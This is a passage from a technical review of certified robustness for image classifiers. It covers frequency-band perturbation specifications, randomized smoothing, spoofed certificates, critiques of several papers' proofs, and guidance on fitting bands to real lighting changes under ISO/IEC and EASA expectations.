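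The step from the first row to the second is harder to interpret. VeriDou's proof that the separate weights can reproduce every blend ignores the limits on those weights. In the VeriDou example, each free weight can add between 0 and 1/5 to the kernel that leaves the picture unchanged, so the central weight never drops below 1, although any real blur has to lower it. The weights also need not add up to 1, and their sum is the filter's gain for the uniform pattern. With the example's 11 free weights, a plain grey area could become 3.2 times as bright. If the experiments used similar limits, some of the additional violations come from changes in brightness, not from new shapes of blur.

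The choice of verifier affects the apparent rise too. At an angle of 75 degrees, Venus found 23 violations with blends and 190 with separate weights and full noise, an eightfold increase. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found 73 and 201, less than a threefold increase. Both verifiers were given the same problems, so much of Venus's increase reflects violations it had missed with blends.

For another group of kernels, widening the set reduced the number of violations found. In one of three groups of 300 problems, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found 81 violations when 20% of the kernel weights could vary and 58 when all of them could. Assuming the wider sets contained the narrower ones, the true number can't have fallen. The verifier ran out of time on more problems, 168 instead of 87. A count of violations is therefore only a lower bound, and a user can't safely compare two specifications without also looking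 at the undecided cases.

Blur was the main danger for the CIFAR-100 networks. Noise of 0.01 alone produced no violations, but when each kernel weight could also vary by 0.1, 85% of the problems had violations. Raising the noise to 0.04 increased this only to 88%. A certificate against small pixel noise would not have covered the violations caused by blur.

Across the five groups, pixel noise alone produced counterexamples for 0% to 20% of the problems, while blur and noise together produced them for 24% to 99%. These figures count only counterexamples that look similar to the original picture. The 24% figure is for a group that includes robustly trained networks. But the figures for noise alone match those the paper gives elsewhere for a radius of 0.01, so the noise in that test may have been weaker than in the combined test.

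A low-band certificate is narrow in the same way as a certificate for one blur. It covers a smooth shadow, but not the same shadow in a grainy photograph. We can't tell from VeriDou's figures how often a network with a band certificate would fail on such a photograph, because none of the tests used additive frequency bands.

### Fog and frost outside the certified radius

A pixel-norm certificate covers grain, faulty pixels and smooth changes if they are small enough, but many natural changes are too large. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, examined this problem for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture, returns the most common label and certifies an $\ell_2$ radius around the picture.

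On unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, the basic version of the method had an average certified radius of 0.461, with the radius counted as zero whenever the predicted label was wrong. A colour picture of this size has 3,072 values, so brightening all of them by just over two levels out of 255 would reach that radius, and fog changes a picture far more than that.

They next corrupted the test pictures in 15 ways and computed new certificates around them. The high-frequency group of corruptions consisted of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, the middle group was mostly blur, and the low-frequency group contained brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The first row for each dataset in the table gives results for networks trained with Gaussian noise alone.

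| Dataset and training | Unaltered | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, noise and consistency | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

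For networks trained with noise, low-frequency corruptions reduced the average radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet, while high-frequency corruptions reduced it by 6% and 36%.

Fog and pixelation may differ in how much they damage a picture, so Sun and colleagues got better evidence that frequency itself matters by adding single waves of equal size to CIFAR-10 pictures. Each wave changed the pixels of a colour channel by about 32 levels on average (root mean square). Waves of low to middle frequency brought the average radius below 0.3 for all three training methods they tried, but the networks held up well against high-frequency waves.

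They attribute this to the Gaussian noise used in training. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural pictures are weaker at high ones, so relative to the picture it alters the high frequencies most. A network trained with this noise presumably learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the gradual variations that fog and frost disturb.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, FourierMix, randomly changes the amplitudes and phases of training pictures at all frequencies. They combined it with a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to altered versions of the same picture. As the table shows, a simpler consistency loss without FourierMix achieved much of the improvement, especially on ImageNet. Even with FourierMix and its consistency loss, low-frequency corruptions still reduced the ImageNet radius by 68%.

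Such drops show that a large certified radius on clear pictures is a poor guide to performance in fog. Sun and colleagues go too far in saying that the drops make the guarantees useless, because the corrupted pictures were outside the certified sets and so none of the tests broke a certificate. Smoothing methods have changed since 2021, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. But the weakness isn't limited to smoothing, since the digit networks that Mao and colleagues trained for $\ell_\infty$ certificates also failed on changes in brightness.

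### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Verified accuracy counts a certificate only if the label is correct, but a system in use has no correct label to compare against. It receives a picture, computes a label and perhaps a certificate, and cannot detect whether someone altered the picture beforehand.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. A daytime picture with an average of 0.6 keeps its label for any change of less than 0.1 per pixel, so its certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is almost 0.1. If an attacker darkens every pixel by 0.25, the average drops to 0.35, so the label changes to "night" and the certified radius grows to 0.15. The new certificate is mathematically correct even though the label is wrong.

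Researchers have used this principle to attack certified image classifiers, producing what they call spoofed certificates. The attacker looks for a change that is large in pixel terms but smooth, so that people still recognise the picture. The change should also make the network mislabel the picture by a wide margin, because a wide margin gives a large certified radius. Smooth changes work well because a network trained to ignore grain may still react strongly to them. An attacker can therefore manipulate a system that treats a large certified radius as a sign that its answer is correct.

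Band certificates are vulnerable to the same attack, and the attacker may need a much smaller change. In the earlier two-by-two classifier, subtracting a checkerboard of height 8/255 changed the output from "A" to "B". A verifier can then prove that no change in uniform brightness or left-to-right contrast, of any size, affects the "B", as long as no pixel needs clipping. The checkerboard lies entirely outside the band, so the band certificate does not reveal the attack.

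### When a network holds both certificates

A network can still fail even if it has both certificates for the same correctly classified picture. Suppose the picture is a 32-by-32 greyscale image, close to mid-grey throughout. One certificate covers the nine lowest DFT coefficients with a budget of 0.05 each, which is much larger than the matched budget. The other covers the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255.

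| Change to the picture | Band certificate | Pixel-norm certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel darker by 12 levels | Covers it | Does not |
| One slow wave from left to right, 25 levels high | Covers it | Does not |
| One faulty pixel, off by 8 levels | Does not | Covers it |
| Random grain of up to 8 levels | Does not | Covers it |
| Checkerboard of 8 levels | Does not | Covers it |
| Every pixel darker by 12 levels, plus grain of up to 2 levels | Does not | Does not |
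| Every pixel darker by 30 levels | Does not | Does not |

"Does not" means only that the label might change. The network may well classify such a picture correctly, but nobody has proved it.

At the matched budget, the band certificate would add nothing to the pixel-norm certificate. Even with the larger budget, the band certificate covers darkening and the pixel-norm certificate covers a little grain, but neither covers the two together. A user who needs that guarantee has to specify the combined perturbation, with one input for each real or imaginary part of a coefficient and one for each pixel. That makes 1,042 inputs instead of 18, far too many for input splitting.

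## Can a guarantee for one band be extended to every small perturbation?

Adding a certificate for high frequencies to one for low frequencies doesn't cover the whole pixel-norm ball, because each proof holds the other band's coefficients at zero. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.4, and the worst change in either band alone lowers the lead by 0.3. Both certificates hold, but a picture with both changes can have a lead of −0.2.

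The same thing happens with matched budgets in the earlier four-pixel classifier, which also had a lead of 0.4. Uniform brightness and the first cosine form one safe band. The two faster cosines form another, since they can lower the lead by at most 0.38. Every wave is therefore in a certified band, but the label can still change within the $\ell_\infty$ ball of the same radius. The worst change in the ball uses more than twice the fastest cosine's matched budget.

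For a linear classifier, one could at least add the two drops and compare the sum with the lead. For a deep network even that fails. Let $a$ be a low-frequency coefficient and $b$ a high-frequency one, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the lead be

$$0.4-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-0.1).$$

Changing either coefficient alone has no effect at all. Setting both to 0.1 brings the lead down to −0.6.

A proof for both bands at once would need all the coefficients as inputs, so it would face the same difficulty as a proof for the pixel ball. The alternative is to change the classifier so that the other frequencies can't affect it.

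### Removing the other frequencies

Let $P$ be the operation that keeps an image's low-band coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With the DFT, the band must include both members of each mirrored pair so that the filtered image stays real. Placing $P$ in front of the classifier $F$ gives a new classifier, $G(x)=F(Px)$.

Suppose a verifier has proved that $F$ keeps its label at the smoothed picture $Px$ for every low-band change with $\ell_2$ norm at most $r$. Then $G$ keeps its label at $x$ for every change $\delta$ in the whole $\ell_2$ pixel ball of radius $r$.

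Because $P$ is linear, $P(x+\delta)=Px+P\delta$. The part that $P$ keeps is orthogonal to the part it removes, so

$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\|P\delta\|_2^2+\|\delta-P\delta\|_2^2,$$

and $P\delta$ is a low-band change with a norm of at most $r$. The low-band certificate therefore applies to it:

$$G(x+\delta)=F(Px+P\delta)=F(Px)=G(x).$$

The certificate also covers perturbations outside the ball, because it places no limit on $\delta-P\delta$. High-frequency changes can therefore be as large as the pixel range permits.

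The filter has to remove the other frequencies completely. An ordinary blur doesn't, since the three-by-three box blur mentioned earlier still passes a third of the fastest horizontal wave. A smoothed picture can also have values outside the range from 0 to 1, which the encoding network of Hanspal and colleagues clips. A certificate computed with this clipping applies to $G$ only if $G$ also clips between the filter and the classifier.

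The filter removes detail that the classifier could otherwise use. If it keeps only the nine lowest DFT frequencies of a 32-by-32 picture, the classifier receives nothing finer than one cycle across the picture. Two pictures with the same gradual variations in brightness then get the same label, even if their edges and textures differ. The guarantee therefore also covers changes that should alter the label, such as replacing the fine detail of one object with that of another. A wider band keeps more detail but gives the verifier more inputs.

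### The budget for an $\ell_\infty$ ball

The same construction works for $\ell_\infty$ balls, but it needs a larger budget than the matched budget. The band set must contain $P\delta$ for every $\delta$ in the ball, so the uniform DFT coefficient needs a budget of $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/d$.

The other low frequencies need a slightly smaller budget than the uniform one. The $\ell_\infty$-bounded change with the largest coefficient for a given cosine is a square wave, which equals $\epsilon$ where the cosine is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. In a 32-by-32 picture, each of the eight non-uniform coefficients in the nine-coefficient band can therefore reach at most $0.638\,\epsilon$. For a radius of 8/255, the budgets are 0.0314 for the uniform coefficient and 0.0200 for each of the others, compared with a matched budget of 0.0035.

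These separate limits are looser than necessary. Together they allow a pixel to change by up to 49 brightness levels, but the most that an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8 levels can produce after filtering is about 16.5 levels. Filtering can double a pixel's change because, in some patterns, the high frequencies partly cancel the low ones at that pixel, and the filter removes this cancellation.

A method based on linear bounds can avoid the loss, because the largest drop of a linear function with weights $w$ over the ball is exactly $\epsilon\,\|Pw\|_1$. But the inputs are then the pixels again, so input splitting is no longer practical.

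### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gets its certificates by sampling, so neither the size of the network nor the number of inputs is an obstacle in the same way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the smoothed classifier keeps its label within the $\ell_2$ radius

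$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice one sets $p_B=1-p_A$, so the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.32 for $p_A=0.9$ and 0.58 for $p_A=0.99$. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes this form as the best-performing of the smoothing certificates.

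The proof asks which base classifier would be the worst, given only that it returns the top class with probability $p_A$ around $x$. The answer is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the change $\delta$. Moving the picture by $\delta$ lowers the top class's probability to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger set from these probabilities alone.

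Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The method abstains if this limit is one half or less. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\,\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$. On ImageNet, certifying one picture took 110 seconds, and 49% of the test pictures were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier, and the base network may be as fragile as before.

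The number of pixels still matters, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 14 on a 32-by-32 colour picture, far more than the radius it certifies, and the network has to classify the picture with that noise added. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.32 also guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about 1.5/255 on such a picture.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56-by-56 picture becomes a four-by-four block, averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter, so $\sigma$ and the radius can be four times as large. But brightening every pixel by one level also has four times the $\ell_2$ norm, so the guarantee per pixel is no better.

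*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead says that the largest possible radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. The bound it cites is proportional to the typical length of the noise divided by $\sqrt{d}$. This bound shrinks if the length of the noise is held fixed, as in the paper's plot, where $\sigma=1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma$ is fixed instead, the length of Gaussian noise grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound hardly changes.

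### Noise confined to a band

One can also add Gaussian noise only to the DCT coefficients in a chosen band, convert the result to an image and count the labels as before. The theorem applies with those coefficients as the inputs, so it gives an $\ell_2$ limit on changes to them. This provides a probabilistic certificate for the $\ell_2$ version of the band specification, for a smoothed classifier.

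Noise in one band distorts the picture much less than noise on every pixel. With $\sigma=0.25$ and orthonormal scaling, noise in nine coefficients of a 32-by-32 greyscale picture changes the pixels by about 6 brightness levels (root mean square), compared with 64 for noise on every pixel. A given $p_A$ yields the same radius in both cases, but $p_A$ will usually be higher with the milder noise.

The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside the band. In the earlier two-by-two classifier, noise in the uniform and left-against-right patterns never changes the label, so the method certifies the largest radius it can, but a faint checkerboard perturbation still causes a misclassification.

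*DeformRS* (2021) applies the same idea to deformations. It adds noise to a two-by-two group of low DCT coefficients that describe how far each pixel moves, and certifies only those coefficients. Its perturbations deform the image instead of changing its brightness, so they are a different kind of set from the band specifications discussed here.

### Projecting before adding noise

Combining the filter with smoothing gives a certificate for the whole ball again. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, reduce a picture to its amounts of $p$ fixed patterns, add Gaussian noise to those amounts, rebuild a picture from them and classify it. If the columns of the matrix $U$ are the patterns and smoothing gives a radius of $R$ for the $p$ numbers, the certificate covers

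$$\{\delta:\ \|U^{\mathsf T}\delta\|_2\le R\}.$$

This is a cylinder, round in the directions the projection keeps and unbounded in those it discards. It contains the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $R$.

The patterns are principal components, the directions in which the training pictures vary most. The proof holds for any orthonormal patterns, so low-frequency DCT waves would also work. The argument is the same as the one above for the low-pass filter, except that it uses sampling instead of a verifier.

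On CIFAR-10 they kept 450 of 3,072 components, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they kept only 150, and accuracy was 91.4% instead of 92.6%. These losses of one or two points are modest, but the band experiments of Hanspal and colleagues used only nine to 49 coefficients, many fewer than 450. Projecting onto so few would probably reduce accuracy far more.

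Unprotected networks are vulnerable to perturbations in the discarded components. Pfrommer and colleagues confined an attack to components that contribute about 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10. With roughly four times the $\ell_\infty$ radius, it succeeded about as often as an ordinary PGD attack. Random noise of the same size did much less harm.

They measure their gain by volume. On a scale where the set of all possible images has volume 1, the median certified region on CIFAR-10 has a volume of $10^{-3175}$, compared with $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing. This is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. But the radius in the directions that the projection keeps is similar to that of ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee against an attacker limited only by the $\ell_2$ norm is about as strong as before. The additional volume comes from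 large changes to components that the classifier ignores.

This argument requires a fixed projection. If the choice of components depends on the picture, a perturbation can change that choice, so $P(x+\delta)$ no longer equals $Px+P\delta$. Pfrommer and colleagues mention an earlier defence that kept the top DCT components of each picture. Other researchers later broke that defence with attacks designed for it.

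Xia and colleagues cite this work and use lower-dimensional noise without discarding anything. They divide the picture into two sub-images by taking the two diagonals of every two-by-two block of pixels. One classifier handles each sub-image, with its own noise, and the method adds up their class probabilities. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the smoothing radii for the two sub-images. A change with norm $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second can alter the label only if $a+b\ge R_1+R_2$. An attacker can split a change between the two, but $a+b$ is never more than $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so the label is safe within

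$$R=\frac{R_1+R_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a valid way to join two partial certificates. Each classifier receives only its own part of the image, and the formula allows for changes to both parts at once. The proof requires only that the squared norms of the parts add up to the squared norm of the whole. Low and high DCT coefficients also have this property, so the same construction could join two frequency bands. Xia and colleagues tested only the pixel version, and its advantage might not extend to frequency bands. Neighbouring pixels are similar enough for either sub-image to show the object, but a classifier that receives only high frequencies may be much less accurate.

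With basic training on CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 48.4% to 52.0%.

### Point clouds sorted by frequency

Some defences use frequencies inside the classifier but aim to certify an ordinary norm ball. Their certificates are easy to mistake for band certificates because "frequency" here describes the method rather than the set of allowed perturbations.

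Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) introduce FreqCert in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, presented at AAAI 2026. FreqCert works on 3D point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses a graph Fourier transform to compute patterns that vary slowly or quickly along the links. It then finds the pattern in which each point has its largest value and uses it to sort the points into 32 overlapping slices of 128 points each. A network classifies each slice, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

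On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 classes, the reported certified accuracy stayed above zero up to a radius of 0.12, while ordinary smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02. However, the baseline used noise of 0.5 in each coordinate, which would destroy most shapes, since the proof assumes that every point lies within a distance of 1 from the centre.

The proofs don't support these radii. They rest on the claim that a small change leaves every point in its slice, and on the inference that no slice therefore changes its label. But the points can still move within a slice, and that may change the network's output. For example, rotating an object changes no distance between points, so every slice keeps the same points, yet a network can easily give the rotated object a different label.

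The argument about membership also contains errors. One step relies on $2x+x^2<x/2$, which is false for every positive $x$. A later step changes a constant, which makes the main radius $K/2=64$ times too large, where $K=128$ is the number of patterns. If the experiments used the printed formula, correcting this error alone would reduce a radius of 0.12 to about 0.002.

Zhou and colleagues also define robustness for perturbations that move every point by up to $\epsilon$, but their theorems limit the total $\ell_2$ movement. Under that definition, the total can reach 32 times $\epsilon$ for a cloud of 1,024 points. FreqCert's "certified accuracy" is not a guarantee, though its accuracy under attack, such as 74.8% against PGD with a total movement of 1.25, is still useful evidence.

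Zhou and colleagues also say that smoothing loses its guarantee on point clouds because small shifts can alter the preprocessing. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with preprocessing built in.

### A low-pass mask inside a network

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, which aims to certify an image classifier over an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball. HyCAS replaces each convolution with three parallel streams and mixes their outputs. Only one stream begins with a mask that removes high DCT frequencies, so high frequencies still reach the output through the other two, and the low-pass proof above doesn't apply.

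At a radius of 0.5, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet, compared with 51.4% and 52.7% for the best rival method. In a test that added components one by one, the stream with the DCT mask raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 40.2% to 42.3%. The full design makes classification about 15 times slower.

One of its two certificates is standard randomized smoothing. The other relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $t$ moves the output by at most $Lt$. Dhar and colleagues prove that each stream has a constant of at most 2 and conclude that a network of stacked blocks of such streams does too. But the constants of stacked blocks multiply, so ten blocks with a constant of 2 could have a combined constant of 1,024. The CIFAR-10 network has about 110 layers. Each block also adds noise once more after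 mixing the streams, which can double its constant again.

The appendix proposes shrinking the last layer until the product of all the constants is at most 2. This would make the certificate valid if the constants are right, but it would also shrink the lead of the top class by the same factor. With ten blocks of constant 2, the lead and the radius would both be 512 times smaller. That is hard to reconcile with the reported results, in which HyCAS certifies a radius of 2.0 for 8.52% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at $\sigma=0.25$. Smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 0.95 at that noise level, or 1.35 with the dual method of Xia and colleagues, so the reported figures must depend on the Lipschitz certificate.

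Another problem is that the pseudocode computes both radii and returns the larger one with its label, even though the two radii belong to different classifiers. After a small change to the image, the other classifier may have the larger radius and a different label, and neither certificate rules this out.

The comparison with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet is also unreliable. HyCAS lists 0% certified accuracy for smoothing at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

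## How should the band be chosen and the resulting guarantee be worded?

The right band depends on where the changes come from. If they come from weather, time of day or sensor wear, a user can record them and fit the band to the recordings. Recordings help much less against an attacker, who can look for changes they don't include. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), also notes that conditions can change naturally or adversarially.

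If 99% of recorded lighting changes fit a certain band and budget, that figure estimates how often the certificate will cover a change when a camera is used only in ordinary light. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose a change from the remaining 1% every time.

An adversarial specification can therefore leave out a band only if there is a reason the attacker cannot use it. Rarity in nature is not such a reason, since attacks have succeeded at low, middle and high frequencies. Someone who can edit the image file can use any frequency. If the attacker can only put up a poster in front of the camera, the lens weakens fine patterns but may not remove them. For example, if the lens passes 5% of the highest-frequency wave, a pattern alternating between black and white still reaches the sensor with an amplitude of 0.025, or 6.4 brightness levels out of 255. For this attacker,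 the budget at high frequencies should be smaller but not zero. A budget of zero would be justified if the system had a low-pass filter that the attacker could not bypass.

### Estimating a band from pairs of pictures

For natural changes, the user needs pairs of pictures of the same scene, with and without the disturbance. The camera must stay still between the two pictures. If an edge between values of 0.2 and 0.8 shifts by one pixel, the pixels along it change by 0.6, which looks like a strong high-frequency disturbance even if the lighting has not changed.

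The user subtracts one picture from the other, transforms the difference, and keeps the coefficients with the largest average squares. Because the orthonormal DCT preserves the sum of squares, the user can easily calculate what share of the total a mask captures. Even when that share is high, the remainder can include large local changes. If a difference has a root-mean-square size of 20 levels and the mask captures 98% of the sum of squares, the remainder has a root-mean-square size of about 2.8 levels. But if the remainder is confined to the 1% of pixels along a shadow's edge, those pixels are off by about 28 levels. The user should therefore also check the largest remaining change at any pixel.

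The budgets have to cover the coefficients jointly. Nine budgets that each cover 99% of their own coefficient's changes may together cover only 91% of the pairs, because a different 1% of pairs can exceed each budget. To guarantee 95% this way, each budget would have to cover about 99.4%. It is simpler to count the pairs in which all nine coefficients stay within their budgets and widen the budgets until enough pairs do.

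A final check needs pairs that were not used to make these choices. Pictures from the same afternoon resemble one another, so setting aside whole days is better than setting aside random pairs.

### A camera under changing light

The numbers in this example are invented. A fixed camera films an aircraft stand, and its software produces 32-by-32 greyscale crops. The operator records 20 pairs on each of 50 days, uses 30 days to choose the band and keeps the other 20 days for testing. The nine lowest DCT coefficients capture most of the change, and the following budgets cover 95% of the 600 pairs used for fitting.

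| Coefficients | Budget for each | Largest pixel change from one coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.2 | 25.5 levels |
| Half a cycle across, half a cycle down | 1.0 | 11.3 levels |
| The other six | 0.3 | 3.4 to 4.8 levels |

The uniform budget is about 46 times the matched budget for a pixel radius of 8/255, so a pixel-norm certificate at that radius would not imply this one.

If all nine coefficients reach their limits together, a corner pixel changes by 74 levels. Suppose the nine waves never moved a pixel by more than 45 levels in any recorded pair. The verifier then has to cover combinations that did not occur, because separate budgets don't account for how the coefficients vary together. Casadio and colleagues had a similar problem with boxes around rephrased sentences, and rotated each box to fit its points more closely. The operator could rotate the coefficient box in the same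 way by adding one linear layer.

The operator then tests the budgets on the 400 pairs from the other 20 days. The remainder is whatever the nine waves do not explain.

| Held-out pairs | Remainder at most 5 levels at every pixel | Larger remainder |
|---|---|---|
| All nine coefficients within budget | 340 | 36 |
| At least one over budget | 18 | 6 |

The budgets cover the smooth part of 376 of the 400 recorded changes, or 94%. However, the band specification contains none of the 400 changed pictures, because sensor noise puts a little of every real change outside the band. The operator could verify the band and small pixel noise together, which needs 1,033 inputs, or put a low-pass filter in front of the classifier. Another check takes less computation: add the out-of-band parts of some recorded changes to the test pictures and verify the band again around each result. Each proof then covers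 only that one pattern of noise.

The 42 large remainders are worth looking at. Some show the edges of shadows, and others show the outline of the aircraft, because light multiplies the brightness of a surface. If the light falls by 20%, a stripe with a value of 0.8 loses 0.16 and one with a value of 0.2 loses only 0.04. When the two cover equal areas, a uniform shift explains the average loss of 0.10 and leaves an error of 0.06, or 15 levels, on every stripe. A better specification for this case puts the waves in a multiplier:

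$$x'=x\odot\big(1+T^{-1}(M\odot\hat\delta)\big).$$

For a fixed picture, this is still linear in the coefficients, so only the encoding network's weights need to change. The operator would estimate the budgets from ratios of pixel values instead of differences, taking care with dark pixels, where a little noise changes the ratio a lot. The band then limits how sharply the lighting may vary, but the pixel changes can be as sharp as the objects in the scene.

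Fifty days of recordings can also miss uncommon weather. If a kind of weather occurs on one day in fifty on average, independently of other days, the recordings have a 36% chance of containing none of it.

### How veriFIRE turned requirements into queries

Refaeli and colleagues took their limits from engineering requirements instead of paired images. Their wildfire detector has to recognise a distant fire with any unit of its sensor, even though manufacturing tolerances make the blur vary slightly between units.

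The blur query has four inputs, each with its own range. The fire may be up to half a pixel from the centre in each direction, and the range of blur widths reflects the manufacturing differences. Intensity ranges from the weakest fire that the detector had handled satisfactorily in random tests to the sensor's limit. The output score must be above the alarm threshold, which the engineers had chosen to keep false alarms rare on recorded flights. Each recorded background gave one query.

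Their other requirement was that the detector's confidence should never fall as a fire grows stronger. The query proves slightly less, because it only compares the original fire with each stronger version, up to twice the original intensity. A detector whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.7 as the fire grows would pass.

An outsider also cannot reconstruct the certified set for blur, because the exact ranges for blur width and intensity are confidential. The set-up description lists 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011. The reported average of 36 minutes per query counts every time-out as zero, and would be about 3.1 hours if each time-out counted as the full four hours.

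Refaeli and colleagues use counterexamples to find weaknesses and guide retraining. When the verifier times out, they adjust the verification itself, for example by refining the limits on the inputs. Narrowing those limits is sensible if they were wider than the sensor requires, but if they were correct, it replaces the requirement with whatever the verifier can handle.

### Choosing a band because it is provable

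Casadio and colleagues describe this tension in language-model verification. Shrinking a ball around a sentence makes it easier to prove, but the proof is of little use if the ball contains few or no other real sentences. They recommend measuring both how many sets a verifier can prove and how well those sets capture new sentences. Sets fitted to rephrasings were easier to prove than balls and also captured new sentences better.

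The camera's operator can report the same two measures. These numbers are again invented. The last column is the verified accuracy on 500 test pictures.

| Budgets, relative to the estimate | Held-out light changes within budget | Test pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 38% | 90% |
| One half | 71% | 86% |
| Full | 94% | 76% |
| One and a half times | 99% | 58% |

Someone could publish the 90% and leave out the 38% to make the result look more impressive. Fixing the mask and budgets before running the verifier, and publishing every row if they change afterwards, guards against this. It is also legitimate to ask how large a budget the verifier can prove, and ISO/IEC includes a similar question, "what is the largest stable domain?" This measures the network's robustness but does not show that the budget is large enough for the camera.

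Shrinking the set of perturbations is safe if the system then stays inside it. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a wide range of environmental conditions and narrows it until a safety proof succeeds. Researchers used it to find light levels and sun angles at which an automated landing system is safe. An operator can measure the sun's angle and switch the system off outside the proved range. A frequency band is harder to enforce because a camera in use records only the disturbed picture, and calculating the disturbance also requires the undisturbed one.

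Another reason to narrow a specification is that some counterexamples are not mistakes. A verifier may alter a handwritten 0 until it resembles a 6, in which case 6 is a reasonable answer. Afzal and colleagues estimated how often this happens by having a group of other classifiers judge each counterexample and accepting any label that about 30% of the group gave. By this test, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for one digit network were not real errors, and neither were 12 of 615 (1.95%) for one CIFAR-10 network. Afzal and colleagues present these as rates for the whole benchmarks, but their counts for all six networks give 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. When they checked the two single networks by hand, the counts rose to 11.4% and 5.7%. (The paper prints 12.86% for the digits, which does not match its own counts.)

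Roughly nine in ten counterexamples were real errors. Letting the digit network give any label the group accepted for the original picture raised the number of proofs from 294 to only 307, out of 993 pictures. The study supports accepting several labels for an ambiguous picture and excluding changes that alter what the picture shows, such as darkening it until nothing is visible. It gives no reason to exclude high frequencies, since a faint checkerboard changes nothing a person would notice.

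### What ISO/IEC and EASA ask about the input domain

ISO/IEC requires clearly defined attributes for the domain (the set of possible inputs) and recommends limiting them in the robustness specification. Frequency coefficients with budgets fit this well. A stability claim must also include at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold. ISO/IEC warns that a local guarantee, such as one for rotations of a single picture, does not extend to other pictures in the dataset. A draft of a later part defines stability as invariant output "under specified perturbations on input", so a claim without specified perturbations would not meet the definition.

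Aviation rules start from the conditions a system will operate in. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) calls for evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain". It suggests asking applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper does not mention pixel-norm balls or frequency bands, so an applicant who relies on a band certificate has to explain how the band relates to the declared conditions.

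The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a consultation on a new issue of its technical guidance, which extends to advanced automation and reinforcement learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that EASA expects resilience to both small input changes and adverse situations, and that formal methods are among the ways of showing compliance that are being explored.

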